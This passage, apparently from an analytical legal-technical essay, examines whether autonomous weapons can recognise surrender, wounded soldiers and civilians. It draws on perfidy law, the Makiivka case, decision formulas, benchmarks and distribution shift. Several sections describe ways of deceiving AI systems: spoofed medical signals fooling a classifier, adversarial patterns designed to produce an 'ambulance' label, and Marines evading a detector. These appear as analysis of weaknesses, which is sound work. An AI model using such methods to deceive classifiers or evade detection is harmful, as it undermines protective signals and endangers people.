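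Ceasing fire to escape notice is lawful. Sparrow discusses a proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only troops who are firing. He expects enemy soldiers would quickly learn to stop shooting whenever such a weapon came within range, and he regards this as entirely ethical. A soldier who stops firing in this way hopes the machine will overlook him or find him not worth attacking. Because he doesn't claim any protection, a program would be wrong to spare him as if he had surrendered, or to treat his next shot as perfidy.

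Fighting in civilian clothes is harder to classify. The treaty lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy, and a ruling reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal database, cites a 1972 decision by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not do it during military operations. But Article 44 of the Protocol accepts that in some conflicts a fighter cannot always distinguish himself from civilians. If he carries his arms openly during each engagement, and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack, his ordinary clothes do not make the attack perfidious. A sensor may still have difficulty telling him from a resident.

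Under Article 13 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a civilian hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy loses its protection only after the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded. The rules on surrender require no such warning. Light weapons for the staff's own defence do not count as harmful, and neither do rifles taken from the wounded. Even if a detector correctly finds six rifles in a field hospital, the rifles alone do not establish abuse.

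### Makiivka, Iraq and Mosul

The best-documented recent allegation concerns Makiivka, a village in Luhansk region, and rests on videos that circulated in November 2022. In one, according to OHCHR, at least eleven Russian soldiers come out of a basement, lay down their arms and lie on the ground in front of at least three Ukrainian servicemen. The last man out opens fire, and the sound of shooting follows. A later drone video shows what appears to be the same group, all dead, seemingly still in the positions the Ukrainians had told them to take.

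Each government accused the other side of a war crime. The Moscow Times' *Russia Accuses Ukraine of Executing at Least 10 Prisoners of War* (2022) quotes the Russian Defence Ministry's charge that Ukraine had deliberately murdered more than ten "restrained" soldiers by shooting them in the head. Coynash's *Ukraine accuses Russia of #Makiivka perfidy through simulated surrender* (2022), written for a Kharkiv human rights group, reports that Ukrainian prosecutors opened proceedings on the basis that the Russians had faked the surrender. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said the footage was "highly likely to be authentic" (The National, *UN video of Ukrainians executing Russian POWs highly likely to be authentic*, 2022).

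The Makiivka footage was authentic but left the main questions open. The last man acted perfidiously if he joined the surrender to get close, but was still fighting if he had never agreed to surrender and came out shooting. The men on the ground kept their protection despite his shot, unless they were part of a plan. Likewise, in Jasutis and colleagues' exercise with forty surrendering soldiers, the captors have to judge the twenty who do not run separately, even if the twenty who run are attacking. The men on the ground may have died in the exchange of fire or from deliberate shots afterwards. OHCHR concluded only that the killing would be a war crime "if deliberate". By March 2023 Ukraine had opened criminal investigations into five episodes involving 22 Russian victims, and none had reached a court.

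Jasutis and colleagues write that US Marines died in at least two ambushes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Iraqis, some in civilian clothes, pretended to surrender and opened fire as the Marines approached. They report that American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. The evidence is thin, because their source is a commentary that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published about a week into the war, on 26 March 2003, before any serious investigation. The reported reaction is still plausible, and it would mainly have harmed Iraqis who had no part in the ambushes.

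In Mosul in 2017, by the same account, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. Iraqi troops told them to come out in small groups, and they refused. Their refusal gave the troops information that no picture of the men could have supplied. Buchan, citing a former head of army legal services, reports that British forces had a comparable rule in the Falklands. Troops still under fire could stay where they were and require surrendering Argentines to come forward. Anyone who refused did not count as having surrendered, provided that the order did not send him into crossfire.

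### Why the picture is not enough

The difficulty for a classifier can be put exactly. Let *q* be the share of surrender signals that are false. Let *a* be the chance that a false surrender produces a particular image, and *b* the chance that a genuine one does. The probability that a signal with that image is false is then

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If a feigned surrender looks exactly like a genuine one, the image adds nothing to what the army already knew about how often its enemy feigns surrender. Training on more examples would not help, because identical images would appear under both the "genuine" and "feigned" labels. A score of "surrender, 0.97" measures how well the image matches the gesture of surrender, so it would be just as high for a convincing fake.

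People who feign surrender seldom do it perfectly. They need a weapon within reach, so one may keep a fist closed around a grenade or wear a heavy coat in hot weather. A system could look for such details to help distinguish false surrenders from genuine ones. But an enemy who learns that the system checks for closed fists will hide the grenade elsewhere, and a frightened person who clenches his fists while genuinely surrendering may be killed because of the check.

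Better evidence usually comes from outside the image. It may help to know whether the same unit faked a surrender yesterday, whether it still has food and ammunition, and whether anyone told the men to come out. Whether they obey the next order matters a great deal. What they do a minute later is the best evidence, but by then the troops approaching them may be dead. The Marines' experience suggests that human soldiers face the same limits, and they manage by giving orders, keeping their distance and searching people.

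### The price of trusting a signal

Suppose that a machine can only honour a signal or fire. Let *K* be the cost of killing someone who truly surrendered and *L* the cost of being deceived. Honouring the signal goes wrong only when it is false, so its expected cost is *qL*. Firing goes wrong only when the signal is genuine, at an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*K*. Honouring is better while *qL* < (1 − *q*)*K*, which rearranges to

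*q* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If a wrongly killed prisoner and a dead soldier count equally, and each successful deception kills four soldiers, the threshold above which firing causes fewer expected deaths than honouring surrender signals is one false signal in five. When 10 per cent of signals are false, honouring them leads to 0.4 expected deaths per signal and firing leads to 0.9. When 30 per cent are false, the figures are 1.2 and 0.7. If no soldiers are present and a deception destroys only a robot, whose loss counts as a twentieth of a life, the threshold rises to 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent. An unaccompanied robot should therefore go on honouring signals even if nine in ten are false.

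These results depend on who sets *K*. An army that cared little about enemy lives could use 0.1 instead of 1, and with four of its own soldiers at risk the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. Article 41 does not allow such a calculation to decide the matter, because it protects anyone who clearly surrenders, however many of their comrades have cheated. Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who signal surrender when it is reasonable to conclude that those people are acting perfidiously. That is a judgement about particular people, whereas *q* describes everyone who signals. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the pressure that cheating puts on an army than for deciding when to fire.

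It also treats *q* as fixed, but the enemy chooses how often to cheat based partly on how the machine behaves. A robot and its squad might meet 100 enemy soldiers one at a time, 10 of whom truly want to surrender. If 2 of the other 90 fake it, *q* is 2/12, or 17 per cent. At four deaths per fake surrender, honouring every signal leads to 8 deaths, while firing on everyone who signals kills the 10 who truly want to surrender. If the enemy then discovers that the robot never shoots at raised hands, and 10 of the 90 fake surrender, *q* rises to 50 per cent. Honouring every signal now leads to 40 deaths, while firing still kills the same 10.

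So the army reprograms the robot to ignore raised hands. The cheats stop faking surrender because it no longer works, but the ten honest men keep coming out until word spreads, and the robot kills them. By this time *q* has fallen to zero, so the robot could have honoured the signal without risk. Once word does spread, men who would have surrendered fight on instead, and more people die on both sides. Sri Lanka's army feared faked surrenders and may have reached this point by 2001, when, as Jasutis and colleagues note, it was reporting that it had killed many Tamil Tigers and captured very few. An army that preferred not to take prisoners and wanted an excuse could also report such figures.

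The lawful way to deter feigned surrender is to make it less rewarding. A game theorist would probably suggest honouring only some signals, chosen at random, so that faking is no longer worthwhile, but that would mean deliberately shooting some people who had clearly surrendered, which Article 41 forbids. Suppose a faker gains *g* when the machine accepts his surrender and later faces a penalty *P* with probability *r*. Faking stops being worthwhile once *rP* exceeds *g*, even if the machine honours every signal. Searching people at a distance from the troops lowers *g*, and evidence raises *r*. Sparrow notes that if a machine fighting alone cannot transmit its footage and the enemy then destroys it, nobody may ever learn of the perfidy. The enemy can prevent transmission by jamming the machine's radio link.

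### Surrendering twice to the same machine

Sparrow gives the example of a unit that signals surrender to an autonomous weapon system, then starts firing as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack. He thinks the weapon could plausibly recognise this as perfidy. But if the unit then signals surrender again, he argues, one would have to be extremely confident before attacking it that the first surrender was a deliberate fake and that the second has the same motive.

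It is hard to establish whether the men faked the first surrender deliberately or are faking the second. The first time, some of them may have wanted to give up while others did not, as apparently happened at Goose Green. By the second time, the man who fired may be dead and the rest may have run out of ammunition. Suppose the chance that the first surrender was a deliberate fake is 0.8. If it was, the chance that the second is also fake is 0.7, and if it wasn't, 0.1. The overall chance that the second is fake is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. This is well above the 20 per cent threshold that applies when four soldiers are at risk, but well below the 95 per cent threshold that applies when only a robot is. There is still a 42 per cent chance that the men mean it, which is far from the confidence Sparrow has in mind.

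Soldiers who have abused a protected sign keep the right to surrender later. The ICRC's commentary, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, allows countermeasures against someone who commits a hostile act only until the attacker recognises, or should recognise, that that person is "hors de combat once again". Software that blacklisted a unit as perfidious and stopped accepting its signals would therefore be crude and unlawful.

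In a footnote crediting the defence scientist Shane Dunn, Sparrow points out that even an honest surrender to a robot looks suspect, because the robot cannot take prisoners. A soldier who knows this can surrender, escape the attack and remain free. Sparrow thinks the soldier would be within his rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no human troops are near enough to capture him. Both sides would know this and might come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

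Human captors sometimes face a similar problem. Jasutis and colleagues describe a platoon that has put sixty prisoners in a building and then needs their four guards back in the trenches. The guards have to leave and may not harm the prisoners, even though there is a real possibility that the prisoners will rejoin the enemy. This is an emergency for a platoon, but a robot that cannot detain anyone would face it every time someone surrendered to it.

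### Deceiving a machine that believes nothing

The definition of perfidy assumes that someone comes to believe something. In June 2026 the lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei asked what happens when nobody does, in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. They imagine a convoy of unmanned carriers at dusk that broadcasts recognised humanitarian codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a protected registry. A surveillance system classifies it as medical, and a second system that controls the weapons accepts the label and holds fire. Minutes later the convoy releases attack drones that kill and injure people, although no human on the defending side has misread anything.

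One argument against treating the deception of a classifier as perfidy is that a classifier has no beliefs and only weighs inputs to produce a label. Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence and to leading "him to believe" something. White, Kwik and Velenczei answer that the rule exists to keep protective signals dependable, whoever or whatever receives them. On their functional reading, a system relies on a signal if the signal causes it to hold back an attack that would otherwise have been lawful. They apply this reading only where the people who designed or directed the deception meant to exploit the enemy's compliance, and where the deception led to human harm.

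This reading fits the purpose of the rule and is probably the better account of what states owe one another. Convicting a person on it would be harder, because the Rome Statute requires courts to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A prosecutor could often avoid the problem by finding a human who was deceived, such as an operator who trusted the label on the screen. The prosecutor might even point to the commander who activated the weapon believing that medical signals would be genuine, though that stretches the idea of confidence a long way.

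The wording of Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture someone. It therefore does not cover a soldier who feigns surrender to a lone robot and then blows it up, although this is where robots are most exposed. Sparrow, who leaves questions of legality to lawyers, however calls feigning surrender to be spared by a machine illegal as well as unethical. A separate article prohibits misuse of a flag of truce whatever the result, but it does not cover raised hands. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues more broadly that the present law fails to stop abuse from eroding the protections of IHL.

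The functional reading must also allow for ruses. An attacker might paint a pattern on a tank that makes a classifier label it "rock", which is ordinary camouflage. If the attacker designs the pattern to produce the label "ambulance", and then fires on people while the tank is labelled that way, White, Kwik and Velenczei would call it perfidy, even though a human would see no red cross. They give a similar example of a signal that sounds like random noise but that the enemy's system classifies as a medical convoy. A pattern meant only to lower the score for "tank" is harder to judge, because lowering that score raises another label's share, and that label may happen to be "ambulance". Without an intention to exploit medical protection, this looks like a ruse, but the images would be identical and only the design records could show the difference. A state could also say that its own system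 had learned to do this without being instructed to. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that testing such a claim would require forensic access to the machine.

They worry most about what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army's systems respect protective signals, the more an enemy can gain by faking them. If faking were lawful, armies would have a strong incentive to make their machines ignore the signals. But a legal ban helps only if someone enforces it, and in the model above armies have the same incentive whether or not faking is a crime.

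White, Kwik and Velenczei think the real vulnerability of AI systems to deception is their consistency. An enemy can probe a system that applies the same rule every time, find out exactly what triggers restraint, and use the same method against a whole fleet. The three lawyers still see some force in the argument that machines would cope with deception better than soldiers do. They cite the lawyer William Boothby for the point that AI systems feel no fear, stress or empathy, and that the sight of a wounded man does not move them. Jasutis and colleagues observe that a tired and shocked soldier may react by instinct and refuse a surrender. A robot has no such instinct, and when it is alone its low *L* is a further reason to hold fire.

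The defending army can also change its behaviour across a whole fleet of robots. After the 2003 ambushes, news and experience made American soldiers more suspicious, but unevenly, and many no doubt went on taking prisoners. With robots, a commander angered by one deception could raise the standard for accepting surrender on every machine overnight. Enemy soldiers a hundred kilometres away, who had deceived nobody, would then be surrendering under a rule they had never heard of.

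## Gestures and movements a system was not trained on

Most people who confuse a machine do so unintentionally. They may be hurt, frightened, deaf or disabled, or they may use gestures missing from the training footage. Developers can prepare for a known trick such as feigned surrender, but nobody can list every way a person in pain might move.

### People who do the unexpected

Wounded soldiers behave in different ways. The ICRC mentions some who lie unconscious, some who gesture incoherently because the pain is unbearable, and some who move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. Moving towards the enemy is probably the most dangerous of these, because attackers do it too. A man with a broken leg who drags himself forward on his elbows moves much like an infantryman crawling under fire.

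Frightened civilians react in equally varied ways. When a robot comes down a street, one person may run indoors while a neighbour freezes in a doorway and someone upstairs films from a window. A fighter might also run for cover or stand still to avoid notice, and an observer directing mortar fire might hold a device up to the glass. At 200 metres, the wide lens described earlier records a phone as about one pixel, so the software can detect little more than a person with both hands in front of the face.

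The South Korean sentry gun reportedly calls out an order and checks the response, a method that works only if the person hears the order. On camera, a deaf man or a farmer wearing ear defenders who keeps walking looks the same as an intruder who ignores the warning. Giving the order may even make this error more likely, because software built to check for compliance will classify a failure to respond as a refusal.

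Gestures also change meaning from place to place. In much of Asia, people beckon with the palm facing down, which many Europeans and Americans take to mean "go away". A villager who beckons this way at a patrol's robot may be inviting the soldiers in, but software trained on American footage might label the gesture a warning to keep out.

Disability researchers have begun to raise these problems in debates on military AI. In *Disability Rights, Autonomous Weapons, and Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Howard and Bernasky (2026) state that at least 15 per cent of people have disabilities. They cite a 2021 report by Gerard Quinn, then the UN special rapporteur on disability rights, who questioned whether AI-directed weapons could determine if an assistive device makes its user a threat. Quinn raised the same concern about software that reads faces or emotions at checkpoints,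 because its training data may be incomplete or biased.

The pixel counts support the concern about assistive devices. Through the zoom lens described earlier, a 1.2-metre crutch 200 metres away is 66 pixels long and a rifle is about 50. Both are thin, straight and close to the body. A wheelchair changes a person's whole outline. A seated adult is perhaps 1.3 metres tall, and the wheels are where a detector trained on standing people would have learned to find legs.

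In the Lieber Institute's *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?*, Geneva Academy researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl describes how such errors arise in biometrics, software that identifies people from bodily measurements such as fingerprints, irises and faces. If the training data contain too few people with a particular disability, the algorithm treats them as outliers, and may flag them as threats or overlook a real risk. In her hypothetical example, a soldier scans a civilian with autism, gets an ambiguous reading of the person's behaviour and concludes that the civilian may be an enemy. The mechanism is plausible, but neither Greipl nor Howard and Bernasky give an error rate for disabled people in any military system.

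Soldiers misread people too. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of which were attributed to human error. In some, soldiers wrongly judged from people's behaviour that they had hostile intent, meaning that they posed a threat of imminent attack. A machine could therefore make mistakes and still do better than the soldiers it replaces. To find out whether it does, testers would have to show the machine and the soldiers the same wounded, panicking and disabled people.

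### When a wound takes a soldier out of the fight

Article 41 protects a wounded or sick soldier only if his condition has left him unconscious or otherwise incapacitated, and "therefore" unable to defend himself. As with surrender, a hostile act or an attempt to escape ends the protection. A soldier who keeps firing after being shot in the calf is a lawful target, but he becomes protected if he faints from loss of blood.

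A soldier is legally protected as hors de combat if wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself, but video shows only what he is doing. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, point out that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. A thermal camera would record both as warm, horizontal and motionless. A conscious soldier may be even harder to classify. If he has two broken arms and a rifle beside him, he cannot defend himself, but the image may not show the fractures. If his arms are uninjured, the first visible proof may come when he reaches for the rifle, which is already a hostile act.

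Umbrello and Wood go further and argue that nobody can determine a soldier's status by examining only the soldier. They imagine a column of Coalition tanks meeting an Iraqi platoon in open desert during the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis have rifles but no radio and no weapon that can damage a tank, and nobody else is nearby for them to harm. The official commentary on the Protocol states that a defenceless adversary is hors de combat "whether or not he has laid ...". Umbrello and Wood therefore argue that the tank crews could regard these healthy, armed men as out of the fight and would then have to hold fire, unless the men committed a hostile act or tried to escape.

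Umbrello and Wood then add Coalition infantry walking beside the tanks. The Iraqis are now even more outmatched, but they can shoot the infantry, so they are lawful targets. This is why Umbrello and Wood prefer "powerless" to "defenceless". Infantry under air attack often have no defence against the aircraft but can still kill the troops it supports. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous drone that flies over a heavily armed company on its way to another target. If the drone is alone and out of reach, the company is arguably hors de combat, but not if the drone is escorting a ground team that the company could attack.

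This reading is much wider than the usual one. Awkwardly, it would let an enemy protect a platoon from a heavily armoured robot by giving the platoon only rifles. It also fits poorly with accepted practice, since armies may bomb a train carrying tanks and crews to the front even if nobody aboard can fight back. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to the train example, and accept that people may reasonably disagree about their platoon example. A critic could add that soldiers who are powerless against a tank may face infantry later the same day.

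Even someone who rejects the desert example can accept the narrower point that a wounded man's ability to defend himself depends partly on his opponent. A soldier who cannot stand but has a working radio may be able to call artillery onto a patrol, and software that classified only his posture would miss this. Umbrello and Wood therefore want commanders to set and change the rules for each type of weapon and each phase of a battle. They suggest that troops taking Mosul from Islamic State faced fighters who could still harm civilians, whereas an army that already holds a city has many more people in its power.

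They also note that an attack can breach Article 41 without being a war crime. An attacker breaches the article by attacking someone he should have recognised as hors de combat, but he commits a war crime only if he knew the person was hors de combat. When an autonomous weapon system strikes a man who has just collapsed, no human may have seen him, so the strike could breach the article without anyone having the knowledge a prosecutor would need to prove.

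### From an unfamiliar gesture to a confident score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, training data follow a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*), and either factor can change. P(*x*) changes when a wheelchair, a snowsuit or a new thermal camera produces images that were rare in training. P(*y*|*x*) changes when the same image takes on a different meaning, as the palm-down wave does when the robot moves to another country. More footage from the original country might eventually include enough wheelchairs, but it would only reinforce a meaning of the wave that is wrong in the new country.

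Suppose a wounded man sits against a wall and waves one arm wildly above his head. The activity model has four labels, none of which fits. It gives the movement raw scores of 2.0 for "throwing", 0.5 for "hands raised", 0.2 for "aiming" and −1.0 for "crawling". The formula described earlier takes the exponential of each score, giving 7.39, 1.65, 1.22 and 0.37, and divides each by their sum, 10.63. The shares are 0.70, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.03, so the output is "throwing, 0.70".

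A soldier who is throwing a grenade might get raw scores of 9.0, 7.5, 7.2 and 6.0. Each is 7 points higher than the wounded man's corresponding score, because the movement matches the training examples far better. But adding 7 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the formula divides by their sum, so the output is again "throwing, 0.70". Anyone who receives only the shares cannot tell that one movement was familiar and the other resembled nothing on the list.

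The share for "throwing" can rise as the movement gets stranger. In a common design, each raw score is a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extract, such as wrist speed. If the man flails so violently that every feature doubles, the raw scores also double, ignoring any constant terms. They become 4.0, 1.0, 0.4 and −2.0, and its share rises to 0.93, although he may be moving faster than anyone in the training clips.

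Open-set recognition is the task of labelling the classes a model knows while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. A simple method is to require a minimum raw score. With a minimum of 5, the software accepts the grenade thrower, who scores 9.0, and reports "unknown" for the wounded man, who scores 2.0, or 4.0 when he flails harder. If his feature values tripled instead of doubling, he would score 6.0 and the software would label him a thrower. A minimum of 8 would still reject him at 6.0, but it would also miss some real throws seen through smoke.

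Developers could instead add a label called "other", but the model would learn it only from the examples they had collected, perhaps of people eating, digging and mending cars. A man having convulsions may look more like a grenade thrower than like any of these people, so the model could label him as one.

Models also learn shortcuts, features that accompany the right label in the training data but do not determine it. If every clip of surrender shows men on a road in daylight, a model can score well by recognising the road. Tests on clips from the same collection will not expose the problem, because those men are on roads too. Viveros Álvarez (2024) similarly warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that if enemy fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, a system could come to treat all ambulances and school buses as legitimate targets.

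### Eight Marines and a robot

The best-known story of distribution shift in a military system comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with comments from Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to touch the robot without being detected.

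All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another advanced holding a stripped fir tree as a screen.

The detector had plenty of data, but nearly all of it showed people walking. Six days of filming, at eight hours a day and thirty frames a second, would yield over five million frames. A somersaulting man has no steady upright outline and no stride. The Marines under the box hid their outlines completely, so the software could have found them only by treating a moving box as suspicious. A human sentry would surely have done so.

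One informal trial can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives only a rough idea of how often it occurs. If the system had an independent chance *p* of detecting each such approach, the chance that all eight Marines would escape detection is (1 − *p*)⁸. This stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches 31 per cent, so a system that detected three in ten approaches could also have missed all eight Marines. If each pair counts as a single approach, there were at most six, and the limit rises to 39 per cent. The story also does not include how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it on the seventh day, so there is no baseline for comparison.

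The sourcing is also weak. *The AI Battlefield* (2023), from Washington University in St. Louis, gives the account in yards instead of metres, but it relies on the same book and so does not confirm it independently. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about AI in late 2026.

The Marines were also looking for weaknesses, whereas a wounded man or a child would find one by accident. Their success showed that the system could overlook people, not that it would mistake harmless people for attackers. Overlooking people can still kill civilians, because a weapon that checks for bystanders before it fires might miss a family sheltering under a tarpaulin.

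### Tests on surprising events

Newer models depend less on short lists of labels. A video-language model takes a video and a question and answers in words, so it could answer "a man on crutches" even if no developer had made a label for crutches. Researchers have tested such models on unexpected events, but these are mostly household accidents, not battles.

*Black Swan* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,655 YouTube clips of accidents, pranks and scares, with a median length of about nine seconds. Each clip has a beginning, a surprising event and an aftermath. In the Detective task, the model receives the beginning and the aftermath and must infer what happened in between. In the Reporter task, it receives the whole clip. Each task has a three-option multiple-choice version and a yes/no version, in which the model judges whether an explanation written before the new footage appeared still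 holds.

| Task | Best model | Model score (%) | Human score (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective, multiple choice | GPT-4o | 65.1 | 90.0 | 33 |
| Detective, yes/no | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2 | 85.3 | 50 |
| Reporter, multiple choice | GPT-4o | 79.3 | 95.3 | 33 |
| Reporter, yes/no | GPT-4o | 60.1 | 92.0 | 50 |

In the last row, which matters most here, GPT-4o had the whole clip available but scored only 10 points above chance at deciding whether to keep or drop an earlier explanation. A sentry has to make this decision when a man who seemed to be aiming a rifle turns out to be leaning on a crutch. The human scores are based on 150 questions per version, so their margin of error is roughly five points, far too small to explain the 32-point gap.

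Those scores are out of date. CogVL's *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026), which announced a contest on the same clips, still cited a gap of up to 32 per cent, but that figure describes models from 2024. Other benchmarks give a better idea of progress. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (September 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6 per cent at predicting what happens next in a video, against 80 per cent for people and 25 per cent for guessing. That is about 81 per cent of the way from guessing to human performance. GPT-4o got about 56 per cent of the way on the Detective multiple-choice questions, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

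Progress is uneven, however. On another task in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing and 80 for people. Later models are stronger. *No Place to Hide* (June 2026) tested whether models report things that are not in a video, using pairs of videos with controlled backgrounds to make shortcuts harder. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 performed best, with similar results, and concluded that recent flagship models were converging towards human-level behaviour.

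Brief gestures remain difficult for AI models to detect. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested how well models could log simple events in synthetic videos. The best score, by Gemini 3.6 Flash, was 36.4 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and invented events. The researchers gave that model about one frame per second. At that rate, a hand raised for 0.4 seconds has about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in even one frame, whereas an ordinary camera would record it in twelve. Supplying more frames would help but would require more computing power. The score may also be low partly because the researchers counted only events with an explicit time.

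Video-language models are also weak at tracking the order of events. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano were given a reversed video of someone pouring water into a cup. Neither model reported anything odd about the water, though both detected an artificial blue tint in a different test. A single clip is slight evidence, but a man laying down a rifle looks much like a reversed video of a man picking one up, so a model with this weakness could confuse the two.

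The same researchers removed sections from 100 videos and tested whether models understood what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but another model judged only 38 per cent of its free summaries correct. A list of options seems to make the problem considerably easier because it contains the right answer. A robot in the field will not have such a list when it interprets a person's behaviour.

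These clips also differ from military footage. The missing-section videos came from Ego4D, a collection filmed with head-mounted cameras. A drone directly above a surrendering man records his raised arms end-on, as two small shapes beside his head. A thermal camera does not show the colour of blood or bandages, and a man who has just died may be as warm as one who has fainted. High scores on YouTube accident videos are therefore weak evidence that a system will perform well on drone footage taken at night.

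Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, come closer to the military task. Besides proposing protective signals that machines could read, they suggest training a model on ordinary and infrared drone footage to recognise from posture that someone is wounded or surrendering. In their example images, taken from YouTube, soldiers who are hiding lie low and keep still, like those who are wounded or dead. This would make the task difficult, because hiding soldiers have no special protection. The paper describes a plan and reports no accuracy figures.

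Hinck and colleagues also suggest recognising combatants and excluding everyone else. This would spare a woman in a wheelchair if the software failed to match her to any combatant, but not the flailing man it labelled "throwing, 0.70", because it would have matched him. It might also fail to protect a soldier who has fainted in full uniform with a rifle across his chest.

### Whether more data will be enough

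An optimist can reply that crutches, seizures and palm-down waves are unusual only in small datasets. An enormous video dataset will include them, and a model trained on it will not need a special label for each. The improvement since GPT-4o supports this argument. The Marines test also supports it in a way, since a general model would very probably recognise a man doing somersaults.

Large models might also learn to withhold answers when they lack evidence. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which evaluated models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, states in its title that vision-language models "encode but fail to express epistemic restraint". If so, a model's internal activity contains some sign that the evidence is insufficient, even when its answer does not. Developers might be able to use that sign to make a model answer "unknown", which would improve open-set recognition.

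But a robot that has lost its radio link can use only the models its own computer can run, and these are weaker than the best models in data centres. Scharre (2024), in the conference talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, said that battlefield AI was still several years behind the state of the art. He had watched a Ukrainian drone guide itself to a target that its pilot had chosen. The software simply locked on to some pixels and kept them centred. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a test of general video understanding published in April, human experts scored 90.7, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 29.6 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 18.2. Open models and chips keep improving, so this obstacle should shrink.

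Rare behaviour is a harder problem to solve. If a particular reaction to a wound appears in one battlefield clip in 10,000, a million clips would contain 100 examples. Divided among two kinds of camera, three distances and four seasons, that leaves about four for each combination, some of which the developers must keep for testing. Soldiers also change their behaviour. Once they know that drones search for movement, more of them will lie still, and a model trained on last year's footage will be out of date. Devitt and colleagues list keeping algorithms current in a changing environment among the difficulties of using AI to protect civilians.

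Simulation can fill some of the gaps in training data. Scharre cites the self-driving car company Waymo, which had driven over 10 million miles without a driver and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo can compare its simulator with real roads every day. To simulate a man with a stomach wound, an army would first have to know how he moves, and actors can only imitate him. Viveros Álvarez warns that synthetic data are often inaccurate and that no laboratory can design in advance for the endless scenarios of a battlefield.

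Even abundant real footage usually lacks reliable labels. The war in Ukraine has produced a vast amount of drone video, but a recording often ends when the drone strikes or flies away, and nobody examines the man on the ground to find out whether he could have defended himself. An annotator has to judge this from his posture, and a model trained on those judgements learns the annotator's mistakes. Testers who use the same labels will count those mistakes as correct answers. An army could get better labels by matching footage of its own casualties to their medical records, but it would learn much less about enemy soldiers and almost nothing about civilians.

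## Telling civilians from fighters

A healthy man who has not surrendered may still be a civilian. Where fighters wear ordinary clothes, soldiers and software cannot tell from his appearance alone, so they have to judge him by what he does, where he goes and whom he knows. These kinds of evidence bear on different legal questions, and a system that confuses them can put someone on a target list for reasons the law does not recognise.

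### Membership, participation and hostile intent

A soldier in a regular army belongs to it until he leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, so the enemy may attack him even while he sleeps or cooks. Armed groups seldom issue uniforms or identity cards, and their links with the people around them are loose. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, therefore defines their members by function. Members are those with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their continuing job for the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped for that job can count as a member before his first attack. The group's recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight. This probably looks one-sided to an army, because its cooks are lawful targets while a guerrilla group's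 cooks are not.

Direct participation in hostilities refers to specific acts by people who are otherwise civilians. A shopkeeper who helps to fire a mortar one night is a lawful target while he does so, even if he belongs to no armed group and reopens his shop the next morning.

Hostile intent is a concept from rules of engagement, the orders in which a state tells its troops when they may use force. Soldiers who judge it are predicting what someone will do in the next few seconds. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, the rules may allow them to fire in self-defence, although the driver may only be rushing his wife to hospital. The experts whom the ICRC consulted agreed that hostile intent is not a term of IHL, and they generally thought it "unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous" to define direct participation by it. National rules of engagement can be stricter than IHL and forbid troops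 to fire on someone who is taking a direct part in hostilities. They can also permit self-defence against violence unrelated to the war.

An observer needs evidence from different stretches of time to judge whether a man is about to shoot, is taking part in hostilities, or belongs to an armed group. Two seconds of video may be enough to predict that he is about to shoot. Judging whether he is taking part in hostilities requires knowing the purpose of his act, and judging whether he belongs to an armed group requires knowing what he has been doing for months. If a model uses the single label "hostile" for all three, the label does not show which one applies.

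### The ICRC's test for direct participation

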